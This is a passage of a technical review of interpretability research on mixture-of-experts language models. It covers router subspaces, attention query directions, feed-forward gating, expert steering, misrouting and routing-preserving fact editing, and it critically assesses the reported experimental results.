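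The layers where copying worked are another reason for the same caution. Copying the final token's whole hidden state had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 and a large effect only after layer 21, whereas a signal that directs the search for an answer would have to act before the model has found one. In earlier layers, the information about the task may still be in the examples' hidden states, which the experiment did not change.

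The other 4,023 dimensions of the hidden state also contain useful information about the task, despite the zero recovery in the first experiment. In another experiment, the researchers started from a prompt with no examples and added the change that examples would have caused. With up to 12 examples, the change inside the subspace gave accuracies of 51 to 66 percent, the change outside it gave 39 to 58 percent, and the full model got 55 to 75 percent.

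### One query direction used by several heads

A low-dimensional signal could also control several heads at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for computations spread across heads. They trained a small dense model with four layers, a width of 768 and six heads of 128 dimensions per layer, so the heads of one layer can again read the whole residual stream.

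They then approximated each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Their method favours pieces that matter for only a few tokens, and it aims to keep the output unchanged when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed. About 10,000 pieces remained in use across the model, with an average of 205 needed per token.

In one layer, several heads attend strongly to recent tokens, and one of them places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. A single query piece caused this behaviour in all of them. Removing it sharply reduced their attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this pattern. The query piece works with one key piece. After the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, the two pieces together raise attention scores most at short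 distances.

An attention score before softmax is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key pieces, so these pieces affect attention directly. But the query piece matters for 96.7 percent of tokens and the key piece for 99.8 percent, so together they act mostly as a fixed setting that makes the heads attend to earlier tokens, and they carry little information about when to do so. The same query piece also combines with a more selective key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and matters for 16 percent of tokens. That pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text. The selective key piece is a one-dimensional signal that does help direct attention, because it varies with the tokens and marks where the heads should attend.

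The heads that attend to the same recent tokens don't seem to copy the same information from them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces these heads read, giving more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary, and found about as much overlap as random matrices would give, or slightly less. The subspaces the heads write to overlapped only slightly more than random. This supports Elhage and colleagues' point that choosing tokens and moving information are separable, since several heads can use one signal to choose tokens and still move different content.

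However, the decomposition misses some of what the model does. When the researchers ran only the pieces their method marked as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. Larger models may also organise attention differently.

### Can one direction predict when a feed-forward layer is needed?

Some tokens may not need all the computation in a dense model's feed-forward layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted a linear map to imitate each layer and measured how much worse the prediction for each token became when the map replaced the layer. Balogh then tested whether a small classifier, or gate, could predict from the layer's input which tokens needed the full layer. The simplest gate uses only one direction of the hidden state.

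The gate predicted this only weakly. Balogh measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 Medium, the gates scored between 0.54 and 0.61. Gates that used up to 12 dimensions were no more reliable, and sorting the hidden states into 20 clusters produced no group that consistently did or didn't need the layer.

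Part of the weakness may come from the labels. Balogh generally marked the half of the tokens that the replacement harmed least as not needing the layer, and the other half as needing it. The replacement made almost no difference for most tokens, so many near the dividing line got their labels more or less by chance. A gate trained only to find the tokens that the replacement harmed badly might do better.

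The gates still sent 25 to 56 percent of tokens to the linear map while raising GPT-2's perplexity by less than 1 percent. Keeping the increase that small doesn't require choosing the tokens very carefully. In layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the layer for every token raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5 percent. If the increase is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, replacing the layer for a random 40 percent would raise perplexity by about 0.6 to 1 percent. The stronger evidence that the gates learned something is that in 4 of 23 layers, the best gate slightly improved perplexity.

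Balogh concludes that the need for the layer depends on context, not on the token's identity. In the last layer, a gate given only what earlier layers had added scored 0.605, nearly matching the 0.609 for the full input. But a gate given only the token's embedding scored 0.567, so identity carried some of the signal. A test on new text supports the emphasis on context. Of 149 tokens that seemed to need the thirteenth layer in one set of Wikipedia articles and also appeared in another set, only 47 still seemed to need it there. Some of that drop is likely even if the need is a stable property of the token, because a token could qualify with just ten occurrences.

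Results also vary with the architecture. Replacing the first feed-forward layer of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map raised perplexity by 513 percent, while the smallest increase from replacing a layer in the same model was 1.9 percent. Unlike an MoE router, the gate isn't part of the original model. GPT-2 runs every feed-forward layer, so its training didn't reward using a small subspace to encode whether to run one.

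## What happens to the output when routing is changed?

The router's matrix determines which changes to a hidden state can alter the choice of experts, but we can't tell from the matrix how much that choice affects the text. If all the experts in a layer computed the same function, the model would write the same words whichever ones the router picked. To measure the effect, researchers have to override the router and compare the outputs. The cleanest way is to change only the router's scores, so that the experts in that layer still receive the same input.

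### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, changed the routing of the colons that Ye and colleagues had plotted in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first for colons in clock times. They then gave the model Python code ending in a colon that should introduce a type, and added 8 to that expert's score in each of layers 8 to 39. The router still chose the other seven experts. Digits made up 79 percent of the characters the model wrote, compared with 9 percent without the change and 2 percent when they promoted a random expert in each layer.

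A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religion words about seven times as likely as a random path did when applied to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The Chinese and English words have no tokens in common, so the model wasn't just repeating the words used to build the path. However, the generated text hardly changed.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reinforce themselves, because a model that has written one digit is likely to write another. Promoting the clock-time experts for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60 percent. But at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Even after the sevenfold increase, religion words had a total probability of only 0.8 percent, so the model would write one about every 120 tokens, while clock-time tokens reached 46 percent when the researchers promoted their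 path in a similar set of layers.

Adding 8 to a score is also a drastic change, giving the promoted expert about 96 percent of the layer's weight, compared with about 42 percent for a naturally top-ranked expert. The other seven experts still ran but had almost no effect. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight to 42 percent, religion words were still 3.5 times as likely as without steering, although the effect wasn't reliable on a second list of words. At 12.5 percent, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. To steer the model, an expert therefore has to be both selected and given a large weight.

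The results support part of Ye and colleagues' claim about paths, since the experts shared by religion words push the output towards religion. They don't show that this meaning belongs to the combination of experts, because sixteen experts that each independently pushed slightly towards religion would have the same effect. The method worked well for only two of nine concepts, religion and money. Promoting the path for nature made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religion words were less likely with the religion path than with a random one.

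### Steering towards experts for a task

In the middle layers, routing for languages a model understands well is more similar to its routing for English. Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether increasing this similarity would improve the model's answers. They looked for experts that ran much more often on English maths text than on general English text, and found 22 in layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3. They raised these experts' scores by half a standard deviation while the model solved maths problems in ten other languages. They used the same method in Phi-3.5-MoE, but in gpt-oss-20b they forced the selected experts to run.

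| Model | Other languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The paper gives two different results for Bengali in Qwen3. Accuracy rises from 77.6 to 82.4 percent in the caption of its opening figure, but only to 79.6 percent in its table of results, and the reported average is consistent with the lower result. With 250 questions per language, a gain of two points is five more correct answers. Accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points. The averages are more reliable than the results for any one language, and the researchers report that the gains are statistically significant across languages.

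English accuracy didn't improve, which suggests that the maths experts help mainly when the model would otherwise underuse them. Steering layers slightly outside the middle range made the answers worse. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention and the threshold for selecting experts separately for each model, so settings fixed in advance might have produced smaller gains.

Steering can have a much larger effect on how long a model reasons. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, used a language model to label each sentence of other models' reasoning by its role, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They identified the experts that ran more often during each kind of sentence, then stopped the planning experts from running by setting their scores below those of all the other experts.

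Across four models and four benchmarks, blocking the planning experts cut the number of generated tokens by a median of 30 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Blocking equally many random experts made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases. However, the researchers used separate development questions to choose which planning experts to block and how many, and the random sets didn't go through the same selection. A comparison within Qwen3 gives better evidence that the experts' role matters. Blocking 200 planning experts shortened solutions by 22 percent, while blocking experts associated with checking or with deriving results lengthened them by 5 and 52 percent, respectively.

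Most of the reduction in tokens comes after the model has found an answer. The researchers went back to 314 points after the first answer in Qwen3.6's solutions and regenerated about 170 tokens from each. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 5 percent of the time with normal routing and 17 percent of the time with the planning experts blocked. If those rates stayed constant, the average remaining length would fall from about 3,400 tokens to 1,000. A modest change in the probability of a decision can therefore have a large effect when the model faces that decision repeatedly and can't reverse it.

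### Changing one expert at a time

Ternovtsii and Bilak changed individual experts in their small models, where each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction. The router picks the experts whose learned points are closest to the token's position, so the researchers could steer a token by moving its position towards an expert's point.

Steering towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "earlier", made such words more likely in 43 of 44 prompts. The median increase was 321 percent, compared with 56 percent for an expert associated with places.

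Blocking the time expert reduced the probability of time words by 34 percent, and blocking the place expert reduced the probability of place words by 23 percent. Blocking a random expert had no measurable effect, but this is a weak baseline. The models run about 12 of 1,024 experts per layer, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also changed almost nothing, because the router seldom chose those experts for the test prompts.

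A different kind of edit left the routing unchanged and replaced the direction that the place expert writes. This cut the probability of place words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts, which shows that the expert's output affects the model's predictions when the expert runs.

Steering towards two experts at once worked when they were in different layers. These are the increases for the two pairs the researchers report:

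| Pair | Each alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Time (layer 4) and numbers (layer 7) | 567% and 19% | 513% and 18% |
| Time and places (both layer 4) | 567% and 44% | 41% and 35% |

The effects of steering towards two experts nearly add up when the experts are in different layers, but interfere when they are in the same layer. The interference probably comes from the steering method, which pulls the same token position towards both experts when they share a layer. If the token's position and the two experts' points are all perpendicular, moving towards one expert gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that expert, while moving equally towards both gives only 0.58 with each. The two experts also compete for weight. This interference doesn't show that their outputs conflict, and a single pair of each type can't establish a general rule.

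Single experts seem to matter less in a large model. Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert from one layer of Qwen3 on prompts where the router had chosen it, and compared this with removing another chosen expert. The difference in the probability of religion words was about a quarter of a percentage point or less and not reliably different from zero. Strongly promoting many experts can therefore change the output even when removing any one of them has little effect. The researchers haven't tested removing the whole path.

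### Could the router have chosen better?

Another way to measure how much routing matters is to ask how much better the output would be with a different choice of experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tested this on correct solutions to competition maths problems. For each token, the researchers took the 32 experts that the last router in Qwen3 scored highest. They sampled 32 alternative sets of eight by adding random noise to the scores, and recorded the probability that each set gave to the next token of the solution. They grouped tokens by the average probability across the alternatives:

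| Average probability | Share of tokens | Router's own choice | Best choice | Router's choice is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

The choice among these sets makes practically no difference for almost four-fifths of tokens, but for the hardest 7 percent, the best set raises the probability by 20 percentage points. That increase was 11 points in the first layer and ranged from 12 to 25 points in the last layers of three other models.

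These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the right token. The highest of 32 random draws from a bell curve is usually about two standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation between sets were ten points, the gap would therefore be about 20 points even if the hidden state contained no information about which set was best. The solution's next token may also be only one of several good continuations.

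The router's choice is the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8 percent of the hardest tokens, less than the 3 percent expected by chance. This doesn't mean that the router chooses badly, because the alternatives scatter around its choice, and the more unusual sets are more likely to be the best or the worst. The router's choice ranks among the top ten for 37 percent of these tokens, slightly more than the 30 percent expected by chance. For hard tokens, its choice seems about average among similar sets.

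Standard training doesn't measure how well other sets of experts would have worked, because the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran. The researchers therefore retrained only the last router to select sets that had worked better. This slightly raised the chance that at least one of several sampled answers to a competition problem was correct. But the gap for the hardest tokens stayed at about 20 points, so the new router achieved little of the improvement that seemed possible.

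Li, Tahara and Sei got a similar result with OLMoE. They trained small networks to pick one of five routing actions for each token at layer 12. The average loss was 2.692 with the model's own routing and about 2.690 with the learned policies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the best action in hindsight gave 2.647, which corresponds to about 4 percent lower perplexity. For every policy, the untrained starting version did best on the validation data, so training hadn't helped. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better policy could obtain part of the hindsight gain.

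### Changing the content but not the routing

Editing the part of a layer's input vector that its router does not use leaves the layer's choice of experts unchanged, but it can still change the experts' outputs and the inputs to later routers.

Whether any direction is unread by every router depends on the model. The 24 routers in gpt-oss-20b have 768 rows in total, so they leave at least 2,112 of its 2,880 dimensions unread. Qwen3's routers have 6,144 rows for 2,048 dimensions, and 16 of its 48 routers would be enough to read every direction if their control subspaces didn't overlap. Even in gpt-oss-20b, an edit in the unread dimensions can affect later routers indirectly, through attention heads and experts.

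In practice, researchers can change what a model reports as fact while leaving most of its routing intact. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, changed 1,000 facts in Qwen3 by editing the output matrices of experts in layers 3 to 7. An expert's output is its matrix W multiplied by its neurons' activations k. They restricted each change Δ so that

Δk ≈ 0

for activations recorded on a sample of text whose behaviour should stay the same. The expert then writes almost the same vector as before on that text, and later routers receive almost the same input.

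After the edits, the model preferred the new fact on 99 percent of edited prompts, up from 13 percent, and on 94 percent of paraphrases, up from 15 percent. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 84 to 81 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the edits worked on 96 percent of the original prompts but only 44 percent of paraphrases.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect on routing in Qwen3 by comparing the experts chosen in layers 11 to 40 before and after editing. On the edited prompts, an average of between seven and eight of the eight experts stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7 left only three to four the same and successfully changed fewer of the facts.

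The high overlap on edited prompts is informative because the method guarantees stability only on the preserved text. It suggests that the model can give a different answer while using nearly the same experts. But a few changed experts could still contribute to the new answers. Forcing the edited model to use its original expert choices would show whether it still gives those answers. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, also changed models' factual answers with edits that preserve routing.

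### From one layer to the whole model

The choice of experts in a single deep layer has a small effect on accuracy on average. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced one router at a time with random selection in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.6 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.0 in Qwen3. They conclude that a deep layer's learned choice adds little over a random one.

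The model as a whole may still need its routers. Qwen3 has 24 layers in its deeper half, so if the losses added up, randomising the routing in all of them would lower the score by about 24 points. The real loss could be larger, since an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Changes throughout a model can be disastrous. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026), disabling half of Granite-3B's experts gave a perplexity of 113 when the researchers selected them by how the model used them, and at least 11,000 when they selected them at random.

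*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) reports that dropping the lower-ranked half of the experts a model normally runs barely affects accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. But when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem, dropping these experts substantially reduced the chance that at least one answer was correct. Testing only the most likely answer would therefore miss part of what the lower-ranked experts contribute.

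Models trained from scratch help explain why routing can matter so much overall when most individual choices matter little. In *Self-Routing*, models with random routing did much worse than those with a learned router, but models whose router was a fixed random projection of the hidden state were competitive. A fixed projection sends similar hidden states to similar experts throughout training, so each expert can adapt to the tokens it receives. Most of the model's performance therefore seems to depend on tokens reaching experts that have trained on similar tokens. The exact set of experts chosen in any one layer matters mainly when the next token is uncertain.
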